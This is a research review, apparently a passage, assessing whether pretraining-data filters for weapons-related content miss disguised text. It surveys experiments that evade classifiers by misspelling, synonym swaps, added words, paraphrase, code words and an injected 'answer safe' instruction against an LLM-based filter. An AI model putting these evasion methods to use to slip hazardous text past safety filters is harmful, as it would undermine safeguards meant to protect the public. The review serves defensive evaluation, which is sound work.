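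| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

The filtered models show almost no knowledge on the cloze questions. On multiple choice, they still score 9 to 12 points above chance, and the strong filter removes only about 42 per cent of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. The remaining lead could come from documents the filter missed, inference from ordinary biology, or skill at guessing. Because guessing works well on this benchmark, the cloze result is the better measure of the models' knowledge.

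This kind of evidence has an advantage over a recall figure because it measures how everything the filter missed, whatever its wording, affects the outcome a developer cares about. Fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. Further training on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, as it probably would have if missed documents had left much hidden knowledge in them. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of the unwanted subject. The filtered models also resisted all but one of the attacks better than models with post-training safeguards did. The attacks included 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of proxy papers.

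Another experiment suggests that counting documents is a crude way to measure what a filter misses. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 80,000 removed annealing documents with the highest classifier scores. Per token, the models learned less of what the benchmark tests from these documents than from the expert-chosen papers. Hazardous knowledge seems to be concentrated in certain documents, but recall counts a dense review article and a news story that mentions the topic in passing as one document each.

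Still, the models' poor benchmark results are weak evidence about disguised text. The benchmark's questions come from the same collection of papers as the blocklist's terms, so a subject the experts left out would be missing from both. All four filters use the same blocklist and miss whatever it misses, so comparing them shows only the effect of the documents that the classifier returned to the corpus. The corpus was ordinary web text and probably contained little that was written to pass a filter. If so, the models would have done poorly on the benchmark even if the filter had missed all of that text.

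Scale also matters. The unfiltered model scored 43 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, while OLMo 2 7B, an open model of about the same size trained on far more data, scored 58. Anthropic's corpus for Claude Opus 5 has more than 10 trillion tokens, about 18 times as many as this experiment used. With the same miss rate and mix of text, a filter would miss about 18 times as many documents, and a larger model would learn from them.

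### Anthropic's six classification methods

Chen and colleagues had the wider target of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six methods, some of them variants of one another, for finding text about these weapons.

| Method | How it decides |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A small language model learns from labelled harmful and harmless text |
| Prompted constitutional classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges the text against a written set of rules, in two versions |
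| Holdout loss | Flags text that a model specialised in harmful content predicts much better than an ordinary model does |
| FastText | A very cheap classifier scores the words and word pairs in the text |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely listed names occur |

The filter makers had no labelled documents, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless examples by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general benchmark of exam questions. A version of the same model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. On this set, the prompted classifier had the best F1 score, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned classifier came second with 0.94. The filter makers did not score the named-entity method this way because it covers only some of the harms.

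An F1 score sets a minimum for recall of F1 ÷ (2 − F1), which is reached when precision is perfect. The minimum is 89 per cent for a score of 0.94 and 92 per cent for 0.96. Recall could be as high as 100 per cent, if every mistake were a harmless document wrongly flagged. One filter could therefore let through many times as many hazardous documents as another with the same F1 score, and an inability argument depends on how many get through.

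The test documents were also unusually uniform. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them all, as answers to exam questions. The top score also came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may have had an easier task because it was judging its own text. The set had no forum posts, badly scanned manuals or pages whose only hazardous part was a paragraph in the middle.

Chen and colleagues filtered the corpus with the cheaper fine-tuned classifier and trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of documents. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent (each ±0.4). Chance is 25 per cent, so the lead over chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant loss on any of the harmless tests at that threshold.

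A filter with an F1 score of 0.94 thus left two-thirds of the measured knowledge in place. Missed documents may account for some of that, and the model may also have answered some questions by guessing well or by drawing on harmless science. The chosen threshold also spared the model's other abilities. The study's data are not enough to separate these causes. The result is in the same range as the 42 to 50 per cent reduction that O'Brien and colleagues' strong and weak filters achieved on multiple-choice questions, though the models and question sets differ too much for a close comparison.

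### When the best-scoring classifier did not help

Chen and colleagues also built two filters that extended the fine-tuned classifier. One also flagged documents by named entities, but it was not consistently better than the classifier alone. They took this as a sign that the classifier already caught much of the text containing those names. However, a list and a classifier that catch the same documents can also miss the same ones.

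The other was a two-step filter that added the prompted classifier, which had the top F1 score. Models trained on data from this filter scored slightly higher on the hazardous subjects than models trained on unfiltered data. This was the worst result of the three methods in the training experiment, which mattered more than the classification test.

They suggest distribution shift as the explanation, meaning that the real pretraining documents differed from the synthetic ones used to score the classifiers. They add that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, while fine-tuning lets a model learn the boundary from examples. They acknowledge that both explanations are guesses. Noise may also have contributed, since the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance and small differences between training runs could hide a modest effect. If the prompted classifier only reviewed what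 the fine-tuned one had flagged, it could return hazardous documents to the corpus but could not catch any that the fine-tuned one had missed.

Whatever the cause, the scores on synthetic documents did not predict which filter would work on the web, even though the web pages in this experiment were ordinary. There is even less reason to trust such scores for text deliberately written to differ from the test documents.

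Chen and colleagues also read samples of the documents their classifier had flagged and found that the samples matched the harmful content they meant to remove. This check helps assess precision but cannot find harmful documents the classifier missed.

Glarou and Jaggi describe a related difficulty in measuring what their models knew about medicine. They divided part of their web text into medical and non-medical test sets with the same classifier that had chosen the training data, so any kind of medical writing it did not recognise would stay in the training data and be missing from the medical test set. They therefore also used outside collections and benchmarks, which they call complementary but not exhaustive. They did not vary the classifier's quality, so the effect of missing a whole branch of medicine remains an open question. Their largest model had about one billion parameters.

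All of these measurements count whole documents, so they do not cover the short hazardous passages that led Rathi and Radford to filter individual tokens.

### What developers disclose

Developers of commercial models have published much less. A 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues lists documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that mention filtering pretraining data for harmful content, including the technical report on Google's Gemma 3 and the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to the survey, none of them explains precisely how the developer judged whether the filtering had worked, the kind of explanation that would include a recall figure.

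OpenAI's account of gpt-oss goes a little further, reporting that filtering cut several biology datasets by about half. That figure shows only how much text OpenAI removed, and the same cut could have left many hazardous documents or few.

More recent documents have the same gap. OpenAI's brief mention of filtering for GPT-6 Astra includes no recall figure, and the filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives neither recall nor precision. Chen and colleagues published more about their method than any of these, but they do not say whether Anthropic trained a released Claude model on data from their filter. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the F1 score of 0.94, or the recall it implies, applies to any model that people use.

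A useful disclosure would briefly report recall on a random sample that includes unflagged documents, who or what labelled the sample, and recall for each language and kind of text. Developers could disclose this without publishing their blocklists.

### Attacks on the models but not on the filters

O'Brien and colleagues thoroughly tested their models against adversaries. They gave the finished models example questions with answers, optimised strings of text to draw out correct answers, altered the models' internal activations and fine-tuned them on the papers the filter was meant to keep out. All of these attacks happen after training, so they don't test whether the filter would pass a page that an attacker had put on the web beforehand.

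Chen and colleagues likewise discuss malicious users who might fine-tune a filtered model, but leave that threat for future work. Their post describes no test against an adversary who writes training documents.

O'Brien and colleagues expect that making their filters more accurate is a tractable engineering problem. They are referring to the amount of good data the filters remove, and they are probably right about that, since more labelled examples of harmless biology should help. Better labels for papers would help much less in catching hazardous text by a writer who avoids the vocabulary of papers.

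Chen and colleagues suggested that future work could use influence functions, a way to estimate which training documents contributed most to a given answer from a model. A developer could use them to look for documents that raise a model's score on hazardous questions, whatever words those documents contain. In principle, this could find a disguised page that every classifier had passed. The developer would first need a trained model and a good set of questions, and Chen and colleagues had not yet tried the method for this purpose.

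## Laboratory tests of classifiers on altered text

For about twenty years, researchers who study spam, insults and false news have tested classifiers by altering text that a classifier labels correctly and running the classifier again. The makers of pretraining filters did not run this kind of test. The researchers usually report accuracy or F1, so converting their figures into recall takes some work.

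### Changed characters

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tested altered versions of nine rude comments from the demonstration page of Perspective, a service Google had recently launched to score comments for toxicity. The originals scored between 79 and 91 per cent. With a misspelling or stray punctuation or spacing in the insulting words, they scored between 2 and 20 per cent. The researchers chose changes that worked, and they note that Perspective handled random changes fairly well. The nine comments therefore show that the weakness existed but cannot be used to estimate recall. The researchers did not ask readers whether the altered comments were still insulting, though with changes this small there is little doubt that they were.

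Google had evidently updated the service by the following year, when Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, ran the same nine altered comments through Perspective and got scores between 38 and 94 per cent. But when they combined changed spacing with one added word, all nine fell below 40 per cent, the level under which Perspective called a comment unlikely to be toxic. Later work disagrees about how much the service has improved. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still found troubling shortcomings in several categories of toxic language after another update. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that Perspective has not significantly improved since 2017. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 scores, unless the claim is about negation. Hosseini and colleagues had also found that adding "not" to an insult barely lowered its score.

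Gröndahl and colleagues also rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research, two that work with short runs of letters and five that work with whole words, and tested them on Wikipedia comments and tweets. They altered only the hateful posts, so each classifier produced the same number of false alarms before and after the changes. Recall is therefore proportional to F1 ÷ (2 − F1), and the published F1 scores can be used to calculate how much of its original recall each classifier kept. For example, when F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.55, recall falls to about 63 per cent of its original value.

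| Alteration | Recall kept, two letter-based classifiers | Recall kept, five word-based classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 63–71% | 25–67% |
| Digits in place of letters | 70–73% | 0–20% |
| Spaces added | 100% | 7–49% |
| Spaces removed | 62–65% | 0–2% |

A word-based classifier has no entry for a word in an unfamiliar spelling, so it treats all such words as the same unknown item, while a letter-based classifier can still match fragments of the word. Keyword lookups fail in the same way as word-based classifiers, because a misspelt term no longer matches the blocklist. Retraining on altered examples restored much of the lost performance, except in word-based classifiers when the spaces were missing.

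Gröndahl and colleagues relied on psychological research into how people read misspelt words, and did not test readers either. They concede that text without spaces takes some effort to read.

Unaltered text from another source lowered classifiers' scores about as much as altered text did. Each two-class classifier had an average F1 between 0.70 and 0.86 on the kind of data it had been trained on, but scores on the other datasets ranged from 0.11 to 0.51. Some of that drop comes from the datasets' different definitions of hate speech rather than from unfamiliar wording.

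### Swapped words

Di Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, the best-known word-swapping program, in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). It replaces words with near-synonyms until the label changes, checking the classifier's score as it goes. The table shows its results on 1,000 texts of each kind against BERT, a Google language model that the researchers had fine-tuned for each task.

| Text | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
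|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News items, by topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Reviews of businesses | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Film reviews, full length | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| News articles, real or fake | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The program relied on the classifier's scores to choose which words to change. When it changed the same share of words but picked them at random, the classifier's accuracy on the altered text was more than 45 points higher on all three datasets the researchers tried.

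These accuracy figures also combine two kinds of error, and someone trying to get past a filter needs only one of them, harmful text labelled harmless. TextFooler could easily get real news articles labelled fake, but getting fake ones labelled real, the equivalent of passing a filter, was much harder. If half of the articles were fake and every real one changed its label, the classifier would still have caught 39 per cent of the fake ones after alteration, which is poor but twice the overall accuracy.

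### Whether swapped words keep the meaning

Jin and colleagues had two readers check 100 altered film-review sentences. The readers gave the altered and original sentences the same label 92 per cent of the time, and rated their similarity at 0.91 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected to asking judges whether an altered text was similar to the original. They argued that people will call two sentences similar if only a few words differ, even when those words change the meaning. They instead asked judges whether the changes had preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of an older program 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). In half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original.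 In one of them, a film that had been a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Morris and colleagues then tightened the program's limits on how much a replacement could differ from the original and had the grammar checker reject mistakes. Judges now rated how well the altered texts preserved meaning at about 4, but the program succeeded against BERT on only 5 to 15 per cent of texts, down from 85 to 95 per cent.

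That result probably overstates BERT's robustness. The limit on how much a replacement word may differ caused most of the fall in the attacks' success rate, which rose again to between 53 and 87 per cent without it. A strict automatic limit will also reject some replacements that a reader would accept. Morris and colleagues added that nobody yet knew how well BERT would perform on full paraphrases that kept both meaning and grammar.

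The largest study of readers, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), found big differences between nine word-swapping programs. Its 378 participants correctly labelled 72 per cent of the altered reviews as positive or negative, compared with 89 per cent of the originals. For two of the programs, readers were right only 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, so many of the texts that fooled a classifier had really changed in meaning. Readers correctly labelled 86 per cent of TextFooler's reviews, which was not significantly different from the originals. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also reports a human evaluation in TextFooler's favour. However, in a test described in *AdvExpander* (2020), readers judged whether two questions had the same meaning, and their accuracy dropped to 71.5 per cent on TextFooler's versions. Poor synonyms caused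 most of the errors, such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer".

The disagreement is mostly about what an altered text must preserve. A film review can lose a detail and still be hostile, so the label survives more often than the full meaning. Technical writing tolerates fewer changes. In a chess lesson, "castle" can replace "rook" without harm, but a beginner would be lost if "check" became "inspect". A reader asked only to name the subject would still say chess, and would count the altered text as a success for the program.

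These studies require altered text to read naturally, but text planted on the web doesn't have to. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat a text as a failure if readers suspect a computer has altered it, as their participants did with 60 per cent of the altered reviews. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download illegal PDFs, who know the file has been altered and don't care as long as they can read it. Training data is more like the PDF, since odd phrasing would matter to the writer only if it kept a model from learning the content.

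### Added innocuous words

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, estimated how many harmless words a spammer would have to add to get half of the currently blocked spam past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Both add up points for each word but set the points differently. Each filter blocked 10 per cent of legitimate mail.

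Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. Common English words could get a message past the filters, but it took between about 850 and 2,100 of them. Far fewer were needed if the words were frequent in ordinary writing and rare in spam. In the best case, 112 of these were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against the other filter. A spammer who could send test messages needed only 30 words.

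Word lists that were efficient against one filter were often much less so against the other. Words from news articles worked best against naive Bayes and worst against the maximum entropy filter, where an attacker would have needed 735 of them to get a typical message through. Lowd and Meek estimated these numbers from the scores each filter gives to words. In preliminary tests, frequent retraining made the added words less effective.

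Gröndahl and colleagues added 10 to 50 ordinary words to each hateful post. By the same conversion as before, the letter-based classifiers kept 51 to 56 per cent of their recall, while the word-based ones kept 2 to 95 per cent. The classifier that kept 95 per cent was trained on data in which most of the posts labelled as not hateful were offensive, so the added words did little to make a post look harmless.

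Adding words leaves the original text in place, so this alteration leaves the least doubt about the meaning. In the *AdvExpander* experiment, readers labelled 200 lengthened texts from each of two datasets about as accurately as the originals.

### Full paraphrase

Rewriting whole sentences is the alteration closest to what an ordinary author does, but the older experiments on it are hard to interpret. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) compares eight programs that alter text, using four kinds of text about misinformation. The results are averages over four classifiers, from a neural network with a million parameters to Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google. The table gives the share of decisions that changed, with an automatic score for similarity of meaning in brackets, where 1 means identical.

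| Text | Changed letters | Swapped words | Whole text paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 33% (0.78) | 90% (0.63) | 82% (0.09) |
| Single sentences, some of them propaganda | 26% (0.79) | 72% (0.69) | 54% (0.38) |
| Claims with evidence | 31% (0.83) | 83% (0.72) | 66% (0.30) |
| Threads about rumours | 19% (0.70) | 62% (0.42) | 41% (0.17) |

The paraphrasing program changed most of the classifier's decisions on news articles, but with a similarity of 0.09, so little of the articles remained that the changed decisions weren't mistakes. The program was also at a disadvantage because it generated about a dozen versions without using the classifier's scores, while the word-swapping program made 910 queries for each news article.

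Language models now write much better paraphrases, but they can soften the text. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), experts and nearly all the language models that served as raters judged that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini tended to make sensitive sentences milder when it paraphrased them. If a classifier gives a milder paraphrase a lower score, part of the drop is correct. An experiment on paraphrase therefore has to check the rewritten text as well as the classifier, and an automatic check is weaker than a human one. In the same study, six traditional text classifiers matched the experts' labels more closely than open language models given only a prompt, so a larger model does not always label text more accurately.

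Researchers have also started to look for the causes of errors in newer classifiers. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) investigates which internal parts of three models cause mistakes on altered text: BERT, its close relative RoBERTa, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier built on a large language model.

### A filter on fine-tuning data

In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that most closely resembles a training-data filter. They assumed that someone had slipped toxic conversations into the data on which a company fine-tunes a chatbot. They screened the data by showing each conversation to Llama-2-Chat, a Meta model trained to refuse harmful requests, and asking whether it would be safe to continue. This classifier had an F1 score of about 0.9 on unaltered conversations. Optimus then replaces the flagged replies with harmless ones and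 trains the chatbot further to prefer them.

Two of the paper's figures are easy to misread as recall under attack. According to the abstract, the defence works with classifiers that have "up to 85% degradation in Recall". The researchers caused that loss themselves by lowering the classifier's recall on one type of toxic text to 15 per cent, to test whether the later steps could make up for it. The response toxicity rate is the share of the finished chatbot's replies that a separate classifier judges to be toxic, so it measures the whole defence, including the extra training. The rate is probably an underestimate, because the judging classifier had a recall of only about 60 per cent.

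The tests with an adaptive writer do report what happened to the filter's own recall.

| What the writer did | What the writer had | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Had a language model rewrite the conversations | The filter's prompts, but no access to the filter | −2.86% and −1.55% on two kinds of toxic text |
| Added an instruction to answer that the text was safe | Full knowledge of the filter | +3.21% |
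| Added a string of characters optimised against the filter | The filter's own model | −52.23% |

The first row is the best evidence here on paraphrase by a language model, and it favours the filter. The writer chose the rewrites by testing them on a stand-in for the filter. In one of the two tests, the stand-in was the same model as the filter, at the same size. Cheruvu and colleagues did not have people check that the meaning survived, but a chatbot trained without any defence on the rewritten conversations became about as toxic as one trained on the originals. They acknowledge that the rewriting method was weak, so a better one might lower recall much further.

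The third row shows that a writer with access to the model itself could cut recall roughly in half. Even then, because of the defence's later steps, the chatbot's toxicity rate ended at 7.9 per cent, below the 13.1 per cent of a chatbot that had seen no toxic data. A developer who only filters doesn't have those later steps. When Cheruvu and colleagues ran only their filter, on unaltered toxic conversations, the Llama-2 chatbot's rate on the harder kind of toxic text was 44.1 per cent, compared with 59.6 per cent with no defence.

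The kind of toxic conversation affected detection more than the language model's rewrites did. Cheruvu and colleagues also tested two commercial services on three kinds of unaltered toxic conversation. OpenAI's moderation service caught 84 per cent of biased opinions, 70 per cent of replies that agreed with a toxic remark, and 37 per cent of replies that ignored signs that a person was at risk. Perspective caught 51, 84 and 20 per cent respectively. Nobody had written these conversations to get past a filter. The replies in the last group may simply contain few words that anyone would call toxic.

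Compute requirements limit how much the good result helps a developer of a large model. Running a language model with billions of parameters over a few tens of thousands of conversations takes little compute, but Chen and colleagues found that a method of this kind takes too much to run on a whole corpus. Pretraining filters rely on keyword lists and small classifiers, which did worst in the older experiments. The second stage of the O'Brien filter is ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, so the experiments on BERT are the closest evidence of how it would handle altered text.

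### Encoding and translation

There is little evidence on encoded text. Of these experiments, the closest to a cipher is Gröndahl and colleagues' test, which replaced letters with digits. All five word-based classifiers lost at least 80 per cent of their recall, and the two letter-based ones lost about 30 per cent. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that a program could reverse the substitution before the classifier ran, because it was always the same. ROT13 would remove familiar fragments as well as familiar words, leaving the letter-based classifiers nothing to match.

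The closest evidence on translation is the good recall on Ukrainian in *SITO*, but those texts were originally written in Ukrainian, not translated to evade the service. The result depends on a classifier trained on many languages and would not carry over to an English blocklist.

### Long technical documents

Most of these experiments used short texts. The tweets averaged about 20 words and the Wikipedia comments 84. The longest texts were news articles, which the classifiers did not always process in full. In the comparison of eight programs, the small neural network and BERT had a maximum input length of 512 units, so on a long article the program had to change only the opening. A long document is harder to get past a filter like O'Brien and colleagues', which removes a document if even one chunk scores high. If alteration got 90 per cent of chunks past the classifier, a document of 20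 independent chunks would pass only 12 per cent of the time. Chunks by one writer in one style tend to pass or fail together, so the real figure would lie between 12 and 90 per cent.

Length helps the keyword lookup for a similar reason. If two listed terms trigger escalation, and a writer disguising terms by hand misses 5 per cent of them, a page with ten terms gets past the lookup about 91 per cent of the time and a chapter with fifty about 28 per cent. A writer who makes the same replacement everywhere avoids such slips, so length gives no protection.

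Adding words should be less effective against this kind of filter than it was against spam filters. The lookup counts listed terms, and extra text cannot lower the count. Harmless paragraphs elsewhere in a document do not change the score of the chunk that contains the hazardous passage, but they would lower the density of names that Chen and colleagues' named-entity method measures.

Success rates that depend on repeated queries are the least applicable to pretraining filters. TextFooler needed about five queries for each word of a news article, so a review paper of 10,000 words might take tens of thousands. The developer of a pretraining filter doesn't let outsiders query it at all. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* points out that if the filter's training data were known, a writer could build a substitute classifier and alter the text against that instead.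 Jin and colleagues found that texts altered against one classifier carried over to others only moderately well. In *Elephant in the Room*, TextFooler's texts carried over worse than those of the other programs.

Alterations that need no queries are a more realistic concern. Gröndahl and colleagues changed spelling and spacing without querying the classifiers, and Lowd and Meek's lists of 112 and 149 words came from public collections of text. A pretraining corpus also contains accidental alterations, such as misspellings, scanning errors in books and missing spaces.

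Checks on meaning would have to be different too. The readers in these studies judged film reviews and everyday questions, which need no special knowledge. A chemist would have to judge whether an altered chemistry protocol still works, and its automatic similarity score could be nearly perfect even if one quantity were wrong.

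## Slang, euphemism and code names in real use

People disguise what they write to get past moderators, search engines and the police. Researchers have collected many examples from forums, chat groups and search results. The writers did not have pretraining filters in mind, so these examples suggest what a filter can miss even when nobody is trying to evade it.

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Reading Thieves’ Cant*, analysed posts from 2008 to 2016 on four forums whose members traded drugs, hacking tools and stolen data. Their program, Cantreader, searched 375,993 threads and flagged 3,462 innocent-looking words as having hidden meanings there. The largest group is 910 abbreviations and deliberate misspellings, and many of the other words are names of people, places, animals or foods. All 3,462 also occur on Reddit, a large public forum, so a blocklist containing them would escalate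 some harmless pages too.

The US Drug Enforcement Administration publishes a list of 1,734 code words for drugs, but it included only about 6 per cent of the 736 that Cantreader found on the forums. The other 692 were missing. The list dates from 2017, after the last of the posts, so the missing words were not too new to include. The 6 per cent figure counts common and rare words equally, and some of the 692 may be Cantreader's mistakes.

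Yuan and colleagues then looked for the same code words on Reddit and found 675 threads about criminal activity. In 48.3 per cent of them, the plain name for the kind of thing under discussion never appeared, so a blocklist that held only plain names would have missed about 326 threads. Seventy-three of the threads had been online for more than a year, although Reddit prohibits them. The search could only find threads with code words that Cantreader already knew, so the number of others is unknown. Yuan and colleagues also report that a quarter of the forum threads contained a code word, but that figure is hard to trust because it rests on a count of 376,989 threads, more than their whole forum archive.

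Yang, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *How to Learn Klingon Without a Dictionary*, began with 2.8 million pages indexed by Baidu, China's largest search engine. Most of these pages existed only to raise the search rankings of sites selling illegal goods and services. The researchers extracted the text of the links, discarded duplicates and overlong phrases, and searched Baidu for each of the remaining 1.3 million phrases. They kept a phrase if security scanners flagged enough of its results, with a cut-off of three. They then used Baidu's "related searches" to find more phrases.

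This produced 478,879 phrases built around 1,522 core words. The researchers checked a random 1,000 by hand and confirmed 943, a precision of 94.3 per cent. They give no recall figure, but the list was clearly incomplete, because they ran the related-search step on only about a fifth of their phrases and it added some 123,000 new ones. Some of the phrases are plain names rather than code. Even so, many were missing from the blacklist that Baidu's staff maintained by hand.

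The phrases also appeared on about 450,000 pages of two ordinary Baidu services, a discussion forum and a question-and-answer site. Coded writing therefore also appears outside the hidden marketplaces that web crawlers can't reach.

### Finding an ordinary word used in an unusual sense

Cantreader compares the words that surround a term in different collections of text. On most forums, people who write "island" also mention ferries and beaches. Members of the imaginary chess club use "island" to mean the Sicilian Defence, so they mention bishops and pawns instead.

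The program needs text from the suspect forum, an ordinary forum and a formal reference work. Yuan and colleagues used the crime forums, 1.2 million Reddit threads and about 249,000 Wikipedia articles. The program first drops very common words such as "the", then any word that has fewer than 20 different contexts in either forum collection. A context is the word plus the five words on each side. Because only different contexts count, a post that members quote fifty times does not count as fifty examples.

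A small neural network then learns to predict each word's neighbours. This gives each word a vector, a list of 200 numbers, and words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. Yuan and colleagues altered the network to give every word two comparable vectors, one for each collection. Vectors from two separately trained networks cannot be compared, because each network starts from random numbers. When the team trained a standard network twice on the same text, a word's two vectors had an average similarity of only 0.49, where 1 means that they point the same way. With the altered network, the average was 0.98.

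For "island", the similarity between the club's forum and the ordinary forum would be low. That alone does not prove that the club has a code, because the ordinary forum may be the one using the word unusually. On Reddit, for example, "damage" mostly came up in talk about computer games. The program therefore also compares the ordinary forum with Wikipedia, and reports a word only if those two use it similarly.

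Whether a word's similarity counts as "low" depends on the other words. Yuan and colleagues grouped words by how many dictionary meanings they have and set each group's threshold 1.65 standard deviations below its average. If the similarities follow a bell curve, about 5 per cent of words fall below the threshold whether a forum has many code words or hardly any, so the number of reported words is a poor measure of how many code words a forum contains.

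The threshold can also exclude a real code word. In the paper's main worked example, the name of a snack scores 0.256 between the drug forum and Reddit and 0.474 between Reddit and Wikipedia. The highest threshold Yuan and colleagues list for the first comparison is 0.214, so the program would not have reported the word with those settings. Perhaps the example came from an earlier training run.

To measure Cantreader's recall, the researchers took two existing lists with about 3,000 entries and kept the 774 that forum members used as code. Cantreader found 598 of them, or 77.2 per cent. They then checked 200 of the other words it reported and confirmed 182, a precision of 91 per cent. The recall figure covers only words that someone had already decoded, which are probably easier to find. It also counts words, so it doesn't show what share of coded documents a filter using Cantreader's list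 would catch.

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, look for euphemisms with a fill-in-the-blank method. It finds sentences that contain plain names for the forbidden subject, blanks out the names, and has a language model suggest words that would fit. Suppose the plain name is "Sicilian Defence" and a club member's sentence becomes "After White's first move I answered with the ___". If a model trained further on the club's posts suggests "island", then "island" is a candidate euphemism. Almost any noun would fit "Why is the ___ so hard?", so the program has to discard sentences like that.

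The results were better than those of earlier methods, including Cantreader, but still modest. At best, 40 to 45 per cent of the top 20 candidates were on the researchers' lists of real euphemisms. The true figure is a little higher, because the lists lacked some real euphemisms that the method found. This output is usable for a moderator, who can check 20 words in a few minutes, but a developer who put all 20 on a blocklist without checking them would escalate a lot of harmless text.

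### Rare words, new words and single pages

These methods need many examples of a word, but the coded words that a filter's developer most needs to find often have few. Cantreader selects candidates only from words that have appeared in at least 20 different contexts. If club members used a new nickname in four new contexts a month, the program would exclude it until the end of the fifth month.

Invented words are also hard to detect because they have no ordinary sense to compare with. One example is "unalive", which social media users write in place of "kill" or "dead". While it was rare outside the group that used it, Cantreader would have dropped it because it compares only words that both forums use. Once it became common everywhere, both forums would have used it in the same way, and the comparison would have shown nothing unusual. Yuan and colleagues added a separate step for words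 that appear only on the crime forums. It checks whether at least five of the 40 words with the most similar vectors are known code words. They confirmed 478 of the 522 words it reported, but the step still requires a word to be frequent and some of its neighbours to have been decoded. *Chinese underground market jargon analysis*, which covers 29 chat groups with 23,000 members, also starts from known code words and looks for others that resemble them.

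A single page doesn't contain enough text for these methods. If someone posts one account of the Sicilian Defence that mentions "the island" six times, the program has only six contexts to work with. Pooling the page with the rest of the web doesn't help, because thousands of pages about real islands would swamp those six uses. Zhu and colleagues found that this was a general weakness of methods that give each word one vector. A developer could reduce the problem by comparing one site at a time with the rest of the corpus, but only for sites with plenty of text.

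Cantreader also works on single words, so it would miss "front door", the phrase the club uses for the King's Pawn Opening.

A large language model that reads the whole page could do better on a single document. It has probably seen "unalive" explained many times, and it might infer from the pawns and the clock that "the island" isn't a place. For a word coined after its training data ended, it has to rely on the page alone, and some pages contain few clues. Zhu and colleagues point out that human moderators have the same trouble. They can usually tell that a word stands in for something else, but may not know what.

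### How quickly a blocklist goes out of date

Yuan and colleagues counted about 25 new code words a month on one hacking forum and about 28 a month for drugs, where the rate was growing. They counted a word as new when it first appeared in the archive, though it may be much older. The 736 drug words average about 25 a month over the 30 months of the drug forum's archive, so the rate may partly reflect old words turning up for the first time. Some words also last. For example, members used one abbreviation for credit cards throughout the eight years.

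A rough calculation shows how such a rate would affect a list that nobody updates. Suppose a forum uses 700 code words, all of them on the list, and members coin 25 more each month. Either all the old words stay in use, or each new word replaces one of the oldest. The last two columns assume a lookup that escalates a page with at least two listed terms, as in the O'Brien filter.

| Age of list | Old words | Code words on the list | Pages with 2 code words escalated | Pages with 5 code words escalated |
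|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | stay in use | 70% | 49% | 97% |
| 1 year | replaced | 57% | 33% | 89% |
| 2 years | stay in use | 54% | 29% | 86% |
| 2 years | replaced | 14% | 2% | 15% |

The calculation assumes that all code words are equally common and that each one on a page is chosen independently. Real lists probably go out of date more slowly on most pages, because a few well-known words account for most uses. They would go out of date faster on pages by members who use the newest words together.

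Most Baidu searches for Mark Six, a lottery that is legal in Hong Kong and banned in mainland China, used its standard name or a shortened form, according to Yang and colleagues. These two accounted for about 33,700 of the 40,300 searches across the 11 spellings they list. The other nine mostly swap in similar-sounding characters, digits or Latin letters. The full name contains the short one, so a blocklist with only the short form would match 83 per cent of the searches but just two of the 11 spellings. A writer who used a rare spelling would miss most of these searches, which limits how far people who want strangers to find them can move from familiar words. New variants still appear quickly. Ten days after the researchers found the name of one gambling service, they found another version with its first character replaced by one of similar shape.

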